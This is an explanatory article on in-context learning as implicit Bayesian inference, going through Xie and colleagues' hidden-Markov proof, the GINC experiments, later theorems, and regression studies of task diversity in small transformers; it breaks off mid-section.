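# In-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference over latent tasks and user intents

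## What it means to infer a task from a prompt

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Developers train it on very large collections of documents, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gives more probability to the tokens that actually came next. To produce text, the program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. The text it starts from is called the prompt.

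In-context learning means adapting to a task from the contents of the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made the ability widely known with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. The prompts typically contained 10 to 100 solved examples, such as English sentences with their French translations, followed by one unsolved case for GPT-3 to complete. The paper's use of "learning" was meant to stay neutral on whether the model learns a task from scratch or recognises one from its training data. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls these two possibilities skill learning and skill recognition.

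One theory of in-context learning treats the prompt as evidence about an unstated task. Whoever wrote the examples had a task in mind, and a model has to infer it to predict the next token well. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) gives the best-known version of this theory, with a proof for training text drawn from a mixture of hidden Markov models. In the paper's running example, the prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". "Physicist" would also be true, but the earlier examples point to nationality.

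### The prompt as evidence

The latent task is the unobserved variable assumed to have generated the examples. It can be a topic, a rule for turning inputs into outputs, or a user's goal. The prior is the probability of a task before the prompt, the likelihood is the probability of the prompt given that task, and the posterior is the probability of the task given the prompt. Bayes' rule calculates the posterior by multiplying each task's prior by its likelihood, then dividing by the sum of these products over all tasks so that the posteriors sum to one.

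A language model has to output a next token, though, and not a task. The posterior predictive distribution is the prediction for the next item, averaged over latent tasks in proportion to their posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{tasks}} p(y \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})$$

Suppose a prompt contains the lines "Japan: Tokyo" and "France: Paris". The lines fit two tasks, "name the capital", with a prior of 0.8, and "name the largest city", with a prior of 0.2. Tokyo and Paris are correct under both tasks, so both give the lines the same likelihood. The likelihoods cancel, so a Bayesian learns nothing from the two examples about which task it is, and the probability of "capital" stays at 0.8.

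Now add "Turkey: Istanbul". Istanbul is the largest city and Ankara the capital. Give the line a likelihood of 0.99 under "largest city" and 0.01 under "capital", the 0.01 allowing for a slip by the writer. The posterior for "capital" becomes

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.01}{0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.99} = \frac{0.008}{0.206} \approx 0.04$$

If the next line is "Australia:", and each task again gives 0.99 to its own answer and 0.01 to the other's, the prediction moves like this:

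| Prompt so far | Posterior for "capital" | Canberra | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, France | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Japan, France, Turkey | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

A further line, "Canada: Ottawa", would return the posterior to 0.8, because it favours "capital" by 99 to 1, exactly as strongly as Istanbul counted against it. A person reading that list would probably suspect a third task, perhaps "name any important city", but the calculation includes only two. Xie and colleagues also exclude tasks outside a given set, because their proof requires that the prompt's true concept be among those in the training distribution.

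Researchers have tested real models on prompts of this kind. The test set in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) consists of sentences with two features, such as an outdoor location and an animal, so a label could follow from either until an instruction or further examples settle it. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two ambiguous examples for every decisive one, the same ratio as Tokyo and Paris to Istanbul. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and the heads that carry task information to the point of prediction gave more weight to the decisive examples. This effect was stronger when the examples could draw on one another. Bayes' rule would also give the decisive example more weight, but attention weights are not likelihoods, so the match is only qualitative.

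Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, tested the sum over tasks more directly. Their prompts mixed 20 examples each of three tasks on country names: give the capital, give the continent, and write the name in upper case. The models spread their probability over the answers to several tasks, as a weighted sum would, but not in equal thirds. GPT-3.5 gave the capital much more probability than the other answers. Equal thirds is the Bayesian answer if the writer picks a task afresh for each line, but not obviously so if one task lies behind the whole prompt, as in the capital-city calculation, because two thirds of the lines are then errors whichever task it is. Xiong and colleagues call the formula an over-simplification of how a language model operates.

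### Log loss and the price of committing

Next-token training could produce something like this average because it minimises log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that came next. With Tokyo and Paris in the prompt, the averaged prediction gives Canberra a probability of 0.79 and Sydney 0.21. Its log loss (in natural logarithms) is 0.23 if Canberra follows and 1.58 if Sydney does. If those probabilities are the true ones, the expected log loss is 0.51.

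Compare a predictor that picks the more probable task and forgets the other. It gives Canberra 0.99 and Sydney 0.01. It does slightly better four times in five and pays 4.61 the rest of the time, for an average of 0.96. The gap of 0.45 is the KL divergence between the two predictions. KL divergence is the average extra log loss from using one distribution, *q*, when another, *p*, is true:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

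Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, set out the general result. If a random draw from a prior fixes the task behind each training sequence, minimising log loss is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's, and the posterior predictive distribution brings that divergence to zero. This result assumes unlimited data, a large enough network and perfect optimisation. A real network only approximates the posterior predictive distribution, and experiments are needed to measure how closely.

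There is some evidence that large models commit to a single hypothesis. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, gave GPT-3.5 models increasingly long sequences of coin flips that followed a simple repeating pattern. The models' judgement moved sharply from "random" to "non-random" as the sequence grew, and Bigelow and colleagues interpreted this as selection instead of averaging over several hypotheses. But averaging can also produce sharp shifts. In the capital-city example, it lowers the probability of Canberra from 0.79 to 0.05 after one line. Each coin flip is weaker evidence, since a flip that fits a pattern only doubles the odds of that pattern against chance, but averaging would still raise the pattern's probability from 10% to 90% in about six flips.

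### Three claims that are easy to run together

"The model does Bayesian inference" can mean at least three things: that the model's outputs match those of a Bayesian reasoner, that its internal computation represents a posterior over tasks, or that this posterior is calibrated, so that a task given 80% probability is the writer's task about 80% of the time. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

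Two models can make the same prediction from different posteriors over tasks. For example, a coin known to be fair and a coin that has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, both have a 0.5 chance of landing heads on the next flip. The posteriors over each coin's bias are very different, but the predictions differ only after a flip, when the chance of heads stays at 0.5 for the first coin and becomes 0 or 1 for the second. Aswadi and colleagues give a regression example in which two priors lead to the same average prediction at a new point, although one predictive distribution has a single peak and the other has two. They conclude that comparing predictions, the usual method in this literature, cannot always reveal which prior a network has learned.

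*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this process as amortised inference. The model learns a rule for turning contexts into predictions once, during training, and reuses it at run time without working through Bayes' rule over an explicit prior. Nobody supposes that a network writes out the table above.

To show that a network contains a posterior, researchers compute the exact posterior for artificial data and try to recover it from the network's activations, the lists of numbers it passes from layer to layer. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports that a simple linear map recovers the posterior over eight latent states from a model trained on such text. The same kind of map failed to recover the posterior from one of the paper's control models, but still guessed the current latent state better than chance. So a successful guess at the task doesn't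 show that a model contains a posterior, which must also capture how uncertain that guess should be.

Reading a quantity out of a model's hidden states does not show that the model uses it. In small networks, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found a direction in the hidden states for each task, and the weights on these directions tracked the true posterior. When they overwrote those weights, the predictions moved to match the new mixture. The evidence is weaker for a large pretrained model. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 statements by one of three personas, and the weight on the correct persona rose from one third to 0.95. That looks like a posterior, but natural statements have no exact posterior to compare it with, and Yan and colleagues call the evidence qualitative.

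### Coherent and calibrated

Whether a posterior is right about the world is another separate question, and discussing it requires two terms that people often use interchangeably.

Probabilities are coherent if they obey the probability axioms and change by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives. Coherent probabilities can still be completely inaccurate.

Probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases given a probability of 70% turn out true. Checking this requires many outcomes.

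*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) illustrates incoherence with a bet. An agent assigns probability 0.6 to one event and 0.5 to another, when exactly one of the two must happen. Suppose a ticket on each event pays 1 if that event happens. If the agent treats its probabilities as fair prices, it will pay 1.10 for both tickets and get back 1, so it loses 0.10 whichever event happens.

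Calibration and coherence can each occur without the other. Suppose that 80% of lists beginning with Tokyo and Paris are lists of capitals. A predictor that gives every such list an 80% chance of being a list of capitals, whatever comes later, is perfectly calibrated. But it is incoherent, because it keeps the same probability even after Istanbul, which is not a capital, appears. Now suppose that only half of such lists are lists of capitals. The calculation with a prior of 0.8 is still coherent, but it is miscalibrated, because only half of the lists it puts at 80% are lists of capitals. *One Probability, Two Roles* (2026) makes the formal point that coherence gives a probability its meaning under the forecaster's own assumptions, while agreement with long-run frequencies needs further premises about the process that produces the data.

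Current systems show the same split. TypeSafe trained Jev, a model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text, for calibrated decisions. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Jev separately about three labels, exactly one of which applied. Its probabilities summed to 1.14 on average instead of 1.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether models' direct answers match the sum over latent variables computed from their other answers. In one example, models saw the track records of some news sources. In separate conversations, they gave the probability of a claim, the probability that a source was careful, and the probability of the claim if the source was careful and if it was not. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the computed sum by only 1.5 percentage points on average. In log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), that gap was 0.08, while the direct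 answers were 0.34 away from the truth. Much of the difference is probably because some prompts used words such as "usually" instead of numbers. A model can reason consistently from its own interpretation of "usually" even if that differs from the number that generated the data.

### When the hidden task is what a user wants

An assistant constantly faces the capital-city problem. Brown and colleagues note that a request to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" does not specify what the table should contain or how it should look. The user's goal is the latent task, the messages are the evidence, and the prior comes from training, which mostly concerned other people. If the posterior probability that the user wants the capital is 0.8, "Canberra" is the best single answer but will still disappoint one user in five. If 0.8 is an overestimate, it will disappoint more of them, and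 the assistant cannot detect the error from its own probabilities.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of such an assistant. In each of five rounds, it recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers. From these choices it must infer how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. They compared two copies of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. One was trained on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian calculation, the other on users' true choices. The first agreed with the Bayesian recommendation 84% of the time and the second 69%. The researchers could read estimates of the user's preferences from both copies' hidden states, more accurately in the first. But when they fed the second copy's estimates into an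 explicit expected-utility calculation, they found that the estimates held more information about the user than the copy used in its recommendations. Inserting the first copy's estimates into the second improved its recommendations, though not to the first copy's level.

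## How training on mixed documents could teach task inference

Training documents carry no label for the task behind them, and the training loss depends only on tokens. The best possible output on such data is still an average over tasks, as counting can show. Imagine 1,000 training lists that begin with Tokyo and Paris, 800 by people naming capitals and 200 by people naming largest cities, with the same 1% rate of slips as before. Suppose every list continues with Turkey. Istanbul then appears in 206 of them, 198 by people naming largest cities and 8 by people who meant to name the capital and slipped. If Australia comes next, about 10 of those 206 lists give Canberra. A program that only tallied what came next would therefore give Canberra a probability of 0.05, the same as Bayes' rule did. The tally has no entry for "capital" or "largest city", but its counts reflect those tasks because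 the tasks shaped the documents.

Minimising log loss pushes a model towards these counts, because any departure from the true next-token distribution adds its KL divergence to the loss. When the documents come from a mixture of sources, that true distribution is the posterior predictive distribution, by the rules of probability. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses this to prove that no predictor has a lower expected log loss than the Bayesian one. *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that this holds for any network architecture, because the argument depends only on the data.

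A real model cannot rely on a tally of what followed each prompt in training, because almost every long prompt is new. It needs a rule that extends to prompts it has never seen, and inferring what kind of document it is reading would be an efficient one. This is a reason to expect task inference, but it doesn't prove that training produces it.

### Documents with a hidden concept

Xie and colleagues analyze a harder case, in which the ideal predictor for documents receives a few-shot prompt. They assume that a hidden Markov model generates each document. The model has an unseen state that changes from step to step with fixed transition probabilities, and each state emits a token. A concept, written θ, is a table of these transition probabilities. To generate a document, one draws a concept from a prior and runs the model with it until the document ends. In biographies, for example, the concept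 might make a name lead to a nationality and then to an occupation. Because one concept governs the whole document, early tokens help predict later ones.

A prompt consists of *n* solved examples and one unsolved input. Each example has *k* tokens, the last of which is the answer, and a delimiter such as a new line separates it from the next. All the examples share one concept, θ\*, but each starts from a newly drawn hidden state.

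The prompt jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", whereas a biography might continue with "physicist". The ideal predictor for documents treats the prompt as one continuous document, so every join between examples is an improbable event. These joins also count as evidence, and they could favour a wrong concept under which such jumps are less rare. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the standard result on the convergence of posteriors, does not settle whether the predictor will still infer the right concept, because it typically assumes observations that are independent or that come from the model's own distribution, and the examples in a prompt are neither.

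### Weighing the examples against the joins

The proof starts from the posterior predictive integral. Let $S_n$ be the solved examples, *x* the unsolved input and *y* a possible answer. After dividing by the likelihood of the true concept, the integral becomes

$$p(y\mid S_n,x)\;\propto\;\int p(y\mid S_n,x,\theta)\;e^{\,n\,r_n(\theta)}\;p(\theta)\,d\theta, \qquad r_n(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(S_n,x\mid\theta)}{p(S_n,x\mid\theta^*)}$$

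Here $r_n(\theta)$ is the log-likelihood ratio between concept $\theta$ and the true concept, averaged over the examples. For the true concept it is zero, so the exponential factor is 1. If the ratio for another concept settles at −0.1, that concept's factor falls to 0.007 after 50 examples and to 0.00005 after 100. The proof therefore has to show that the ratio has a negative limit for every concept other than the true one.

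That would be easy if each example were a separate document, because their likelihoods would simply multiply. In a prompt, the hidden state carries information across each join. Xie and colleagues assume that certain hidden states always emit the delimiter and that no other state does, so a new line reveals that the hidden state is one of these. They also put upper and lower limits on the probability of entering such a state or starting in one. The likelihood of the whole prompt is then the product of the likelihoods of its examples, up to a bounded factor for each join. In the limit of many examples,

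$$\lim_{n\to\infty} r_n(\theta) \;<\; -\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)\;+\;\epsilon_{\text{start}}\;+\;\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

Each term $\mathrm{KL}_j$ is the average evidence against the rival from the *j*-th token of an example. The error $\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$ is large when a rival concept can make new lines much more probable than the true concept does. The error $\epsilon_{\text{start}}$ allows for examples that begin in hidden states where a document with the true concept would rarely begin. The distinguishability condition requires the sum of the KL terms to exceed the sum of the two errors for every rival.

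Both sides of this condition are measured per example, so if it fails, adding more examples cannot make it hold. Longer examples can, because they add KL terms while the errors stay fixed, provided that the concepts assign different probabilities to the extra tokens.

The capital-city prompt shows how demanding the condition is. The "capital" and "largest city" tasks differ only in their answers. A country like Turkey, where the two answers differ, provides about 4.5 units of evidence on average (in natural logarithms), so if one country in five is of that kind, an example provides an average of 0.9. The error $\epsilon_{\text{start}}$ is the logarithm of 1/*c*, where *c* is the smallest probability that the true concept assigns to any starting state. With 100 hidden states, *c* is at most 0.01, so the error is at least 4.6. The evidence per example is far below this, so the prompt fails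 the condition, although a Bayesian who knew how prompts are built would soon identify the task. The errors are worst-case bounds, so the condition is sufficient for success but not necessary.

When the condition holds, the posterior concentrates on the true concept. However, the predictor's guess about the hidden state at the start of the unsolved input still comes from documents rather than prompts. Xie and colleagues assume that this mismatch is small compared with the gap in probability between the best answer and the runner-up, so it changes the predicted probabilities by less than half of that gap and cannot change which answer is most probable. They conclude in Theorem 1 that as the number of examples grows without limit, the predictor's most probable answer becomes the best answer for the task, and its error rate becomes the lowest possible.

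The theorem guarantees only which answer ranks first. The probability assigned to that answer may still be off by almost half the gap, so the theorem does not establish calibration even for the ideal predictor.

### When concepts are too close to tell apart

A rival that fails the condition has a small total KL divergence from the true concept, smaller than the two errors. Its predictions must then be fairly similar to the true ones, so including them in the average should do limited harm. But the condition adds up differences over all *k* tokens, while the test scores only the last, so a rival could agree with the true concept on everything except the answer, as "largest city" does.

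Theorem 2 excludes this by assuming that concepts vary smoothly, so that a small change in the concept produces a comparably small change at every token position. Theorem 3 drops the smoothness assumption but cuts the test input at a random length between 2 and *k*, so that predictions of intermediate tokens also count. In both cases the bound on the extra error shrinks as examples get longer. Xie and colleagues describe the decline as roughly 1/*k*. For small errors, though, the function they use to convert KL divergence into error rate behaves like a square root, so the guaranteed decline is closer to 1/√*k*.

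### The GINC experiments

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built GINC, an artificial language whose tokens are meaningless strings of letters. Each hidden state combines one of ten entities with one of ten properties, and a fixed table gives the token for each pair. The entity usually stays the same between steps while the property changes, much as a biography stays with one person while moving from name to nationality. A concept is the table of transitions between properties. The training set had 1,000 documents, with about 10 million tokens, drawn equally from five concepts.

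The experiments used Transformers, the architecture behind GPT models, with 4, 12 and 16 layers, and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and updates a memory. The prompts had up to 64 examples of 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens. The correct answer was always the most probable one, so a perfect predictor would score 100%. For both architectures, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples.

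The table gives results for 64 examples of ten tokens each, averaged over five training runs. Validation loss is the average log loss on documents held back from training.

| Network | Validation loss, 50-token vocabulary | Accuracy, 50-token vocabulary | Accuracy, 100-token vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% | 67.4% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% | 84.6% |
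| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% | 88.7% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% | 95.8% |

Xie and colleagues point out that the two larger Transformers had the same loss but different accuracy, though for the smaller vocabulary that difference is within the margin of error. The LSTM is a clearer case, with a slightly worse loss than the 16-layer Transformer but accuracy 11 points higher. Xie and colleagues suggest that this is because an LSTM resembles a hidden Markov model more closely than a Transformer does. Whatever the reason, two networks can predict documents almost equally well and still perform very differently on prompts, because prompts are so unlike documents that the training loss hardly measures performance on them.

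When trained on a single concept instead of a mixture, a 4-layer Transformer gained nothing from additional examples. In-context learning also failed after training on random text that contained every possible transition between tokens, so exposure to varied transitions is not enough. The network trained on the normal mixture failed on prompts from five new concepts. A posterior confined to the training concepts would be expected to fail this way, but five training concepts are very few to generalise from, and regression experiments have since used many more.

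The order of the examples also affected accuracy. Xie and colleagues tried all 24 orders of ten sets of four examples, and accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points within a set. Some of this variation could be correct behaviour. In hidden Markov documents, the state carries over each join, so even an exact Bayesian calculation can depend on order. The experiment does not separate this effect from errors by the network. In a variant with twelve concepts and more predictable transitions, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, then recovered as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar prompt format initially interferes with the network's predictions, which fits the role of the joins in the proof.

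"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" tested the prediction that longer examples improve accuracy, using GPT-3 on LAMBADA, a passage-completion test. Accuracy was 69.8% with five examples of 200 to 300 characters and 70.7% with five of 500 to 600 characters, even though the test passages were short. Repeating the five short examples gave 69.6%, while using ten different short examples gave 71.4%. These results agree with the theory, but the gain from longer examples is less than one percentage point.

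### Later theorems with weaker assumptions

*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) drops the unrealistic assumptions that hidden Markov models generate the documents and that a prompt contains infinitely many examples. It allows documents to come from any mixture of tasks that meets three conditions. Text before and after a new line must be approximately independent once the task is fixed, every token must always have some minimum probability, and every task must have some minimum prior probability. The likelihood of a wrong task relative to the right one then falls exponentially with the number of examples, and the number needed for a given accuracy grows only polynomially.

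In exchange for its weaker assumptions, the main theorem requires any two tasks to differ by more than a threshold that depends on the minimum token probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that probability cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the threshold is at least 10.8 units per example. Even the Turkey example provides only 4.5 units. Wies and colleagues also allow for imperfect training, but they require the network's probabilities to be nearly right after every possible text. Low average loss on documents cannot guarantee that, and Zhang and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic.

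Zhang and colleagues call the average over tasks by its statistical name, Bayesian model averaging. They bound the cost of not knowing the task. The total probability of the examples is a sum over tasks, so it is at least the prior of the true task multiplied by the likelihood under that task. Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of examples *t* gives

$$\text{average extra log loss} \;\le\; \frac{1}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{p(\text{true task})}$$

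Compared with a predictor that knew the task from the start, the total extra loss for "largest city", with a prior of 0.2, is at most 1.61 however long the list. For a task with a prior of one in a million, it is at most 13.8. The bound is larger for rarer tasks but still finite, so a user with a very unusual goal can still be understood if the goal has some prior probability and the user supplies enough evidence. If the prior is zero, the bound is infinite.

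Jeon and colleagues obtain a matching result for the average over tasks. They split the expected log loss into an irreducible part, which remains even when the task is known, and an estimation part, which equals the information that the text carries about the task. The total estimation loss cannot exceed the entropy (average surprise) of the prior. For priors of 0.8 and 0.2 that is 0.50, which is also the average of Zhang and colleagues' bound over the two tasks. The result does not need the assumption, made in earlier error bounds, that the beginning of a text quickly stops affecting what follows. For a model trained on many documents, the loss has a further term for what the documents have in common that the model has not yet learned. However, the main results describe the best achievable predictor, which training may not reach.

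Zhang and colleagues do cover trained Transformers. Their bound includes the error left over from training, multiplied by a constant that measures how much more common a prompt is in use than in the training data. If a prompt has 20 unnatural joins, each 100 times rarer in documents than in prompts, the constant is about 10^40, and the bound is useless unless the training error is extremely small.

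Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, avoid the mismatch by training on sequences of examples that already look like prompts. They work with numerical predictions and squared error, which splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{Bayes gap} + \text{posterior variance}$$

The Bayes gap is the distance between the trained model and the ideal predictor, and more training data can reduce it. The posterior variance is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after the examples, and training cannot remove it. Even an assistant with a perfect model of its users would be uncertain after an ambiguous request, and only more information from the user could reduce that uncertainty.

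Wakayama and Suzuki's theorem also separates the type of task from its details. If each example favours the true type on average, the error from confusing types falls exponentially with the number of examples, leaving the difficulty of learning the details within that type. A GPT-2-style network followed this pattern on artificial regression problems, but the bound on the Bayes gap applies to a simplified Transformer that gives every example equal attention. They also show that the gap can widen in proportion to how far the inputs shift between training and use. This result holds the distribution of tasks fixed, so it does not cover users whose goals differ from those of the people who wrote the training text.

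### From the ideal predictor to real language models

Most of these results concern artificial data or no data at all, as Mao and colleagues observe. In *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested one such account on ordinary language models. They replace the hidden Markov model with something closer to a topic model, in which a latent concept summarises everything in the prompt that matters for the continuation. Their theorem states that in-context classification matches the best possible classifier only if the posterior puts all its weight on the true task. This condition is too strict, because a posterior of 0.8 for "capital" already makes Canberra the top answer, as certainty would.

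The theorem nevertheless led to a useful method. For each task, Wang, Zhu and colleagues taught GPT2-large ten new "concept tokens" while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They then ranked 100 candidate examples by how strongly each one led the model to predict those tokens, and put the top four in the prompt. Across eight text-classification datasets and eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, this improved accuracy by an average of 12.5% over random examples. Replacing the learned tokens with random ones removed the benefit. On 200 mathematical word problems, examples chosen by the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 76.5% to 81.2%.

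Some examples identify a task better than others, and a small model can find ones that also help much larger models. This supports the idea that prompts convey a task, but it is weaker evidence for Bayesian averaging, because almost any mechanism that extracts a task from examples would benefit from clearer ones. *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023) starts from the same mixture of hidden Markov models but explains the predictions as kernel regression, which averages the answers of earlier examples, weighted by their similarity to the new input. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li et al., 2023) reviews other candidates, including attention heads that copy earlier patterns and computations that resemble gradient descent. A proof about the ideal output does not show which of these mechanisms a model uses.

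Real text also lacks an agreed list of concepts. Xie and colleagues treat a concept as a transition table. Wang, Zhu and colleagues treat it as something like a topic, and other researchers identify it with a pattern in a model's activations. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) allows anything from a writing style to the weights of a regression problem, as long as the context reveals it and it helps prediction. Researchers also make different assumptions about the number of concepts. The theorem of Wies and colleagues requires a minimum prior for each concept, which implies a finite number. If each prior is at least 0.001, for example, there can be at most 1,000 concepts. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) gives a guarantee that allows for heavy-tailed priors, which include many rare tasks, and for examples that depend on one another.

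The freedom to choose what counts as a "concept" can make the Bayesian claim empty. If the concept is the complete text of the document, then every language model that predicts one token at a time is Bayesian, even a very bad one. Such a model assigns a probability to every complete text, and its next-token predictions are exactly the posterior predictive distribution over those texts. The claim has content only when the concept is simpler than the text, such as a task that, once known, makes the examples independent of one another.

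*Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) treats the fact that we neither know nor control the latent variable as a major obstacle. It proposes training a Transformer on contexts that begin with data from several related tasks, followed by data from the task of interest. The earlier data show which tasks are common, so an experimenter can change the prior by changing the context.

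## What small transformers compute when the true answer is known

Nobody knows the tasks behind natural text, so researchers who want to test a network against an exact Bayesian answer invent the tasks themselves. They choose a prior over tasks and a rule for how each task generates data, then train a small transformer on the resulting sequences. They compare its predictions with those of a reference Bayesian model, an exact calculation that uses a stated prior and likelihood.

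Müller and colleagues turned this recipe into a practical tool in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2022). Their prior-data fitted networks train on artificial datasets drawn from a chosen prior. A trained network then takes a new dataset as its prompt and outputs an approximate posterior predictive distribution, with no further training. For numerical answers, it divides the range into bins and gives each bin a probability. Aswadi and colleagues describe TabPFN, a later network of this kind, as the state of the art on small real-world tables.

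Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024) used the same approach to test the Bayesian theory on families of linear and nonlinear functions. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) summarise the result as evidence that high-capacity transformers often mimic the Bayesian predictor. But a network trained on a limited set of tasks could have a prior over only those tasks, or over the wider range from which they came.

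### Two priors for one network

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that separates these possibilities. A task is a list of eight weights, *w*. Each example pairs an input *x*, made of eight random numbers, with a target *y*, which is the weighted sum *w·x* plus noise of variance σ² = 0.25. The network sees up to 16 examples that share the same weights and predicts each target from the pairs before it. Before training, the researchers drew *M* tasks from a standard normal distribution, and every training sequence used one of them.

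The training loss was squared error, so the ideal output is the mean of the posterior predictive distribution. For a prior that gives each of the *M* training tasks equal probability, the best estimate of the weights after *k* examples is

$$\hat w_{\text{train}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}e^{-E_l/2\sigma^2}}\;w_i,\qquad E_i=\sum_{j=1}^{k}(y_j-w_i\cdot x_j)^2$$

Here $E_i$ is the total squared error of task *i* on the examples so far, and the fraction is that task's posterior probability. Later work calls this the memorising predictor.

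Its rival takes the whole normal distribution as the prior. The negative logarithm of the posterior is then $\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-w\cdot x_j)^2+\frac12\|w\|^2$, plus a constant. The weights that minimise it are

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

where the rows of *X* are the inputs, *y* lists the targets and *I* is the identity matrix. This is ridge regression, a least-squares fit that pulls the weights towards zero. The posterior is itself normal, so its peak is also its mean.

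Suppose each task has a single weight, the training tasks had weights 1 and −1, and a new prompt comes from a task with weight 0.5. The prompt has four examples, each with *x* = 1 and, ignoring noise, *y* = 0.5. The memorising predictor estimates the weight as 1.00, because it allows only 1 and −1, and 1 fits the examples far better. Ridge regression estimates 0.47. After 16 examples, ridge regression estimates 0.49, while the memorising predictor puts even more probability on the wrong weight, 1.

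With up to about 64 training tasks, the network of Raventós and colleagues behaved like the memorising predictor, performing close to optimally on those tasks and much worse than ridge regression on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. The memorising predictor also approaches ridge regression as its list of tasks grows, but it needs far more tasks to do so than the network did.

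To locate the change, the researchers kept the set of tasks fixed and trained on more sequences from each task. Below a task-diversity threshold, which lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra sequences made the network more like the memorising predictor. Above the threshold, they brought it closer to ridge regression, although one would expect more training on the same tasks to favour memorising in any network. A smaller network had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

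Above the threshold, the network is non-Bayesian relative to its training prior. Every training sequence came from one of the *M* tasks, so the memorising predictor has the lowest possible expected training loss, and the network's loss was higher. A Bayesian with that prior would give no probability to any other task, but the network behaves as if it had a wider prior, which lets it solve new tasks.

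Raventós and colleagues tested some less interesting explanations. One was that the network memorised the tasks imprecisely. To imitate this, they replaced each task in the memorising predictor's prior with a small normal distribution, whose width they tuned for the best results on new tasks. The network still did better than this predictor. Another explanation was that the network needed more training, but training the smaller network four times as long did not change its threshold. A third was that the network was simply biased towards ridge regression. But when the tasks came from a Laplace distribution, for which ridge regression is not optimal, networks above the threshold matched the optimal predictor.

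The threshold rose only in rough proportion to the number of weights, from about 16,000 tasks with 8 weights to about 65,000 with 32. By contrast, the number of tasks needed to cover the space densely grows exponentially with the number of weights. This matters because the tasks developers care about may be much more varied than those in the training data. Raventós and colleagues give the example of all the instructions people might want an AI assistant to follow.

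### Why training would accept a higher loss

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the switch as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They treat a network's output as a weighted average of the memorising predictor and a generalising predictor, which in regression is ridge regression. The weights depend on *N*, the amount of training:

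$$\log\frac{P(\text{memorising})}{P(\text{generalising})}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L\;-\;\log 2\,\bigl(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\bigr)$$

ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. $K_M$ and $K_G$ measure the complexity of the memorising and generalising predictors, estimated by compressing the code and data each needs. The memorising predictor needs the full list of tasks, so $K_M$ grows as tasks are added. The researchers fit α, β and γ to the behaviour of trained networks.

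Early in training *N* is small, so the complexity term dominates and favours the generalising predictor. The loss term grows with *N* and eventually favours the memorising one. A network can therefore learn to solve new tasks and later lose the ability, a pattern known as transient generalisation. Setting the two terms equal gives the time of the switch:

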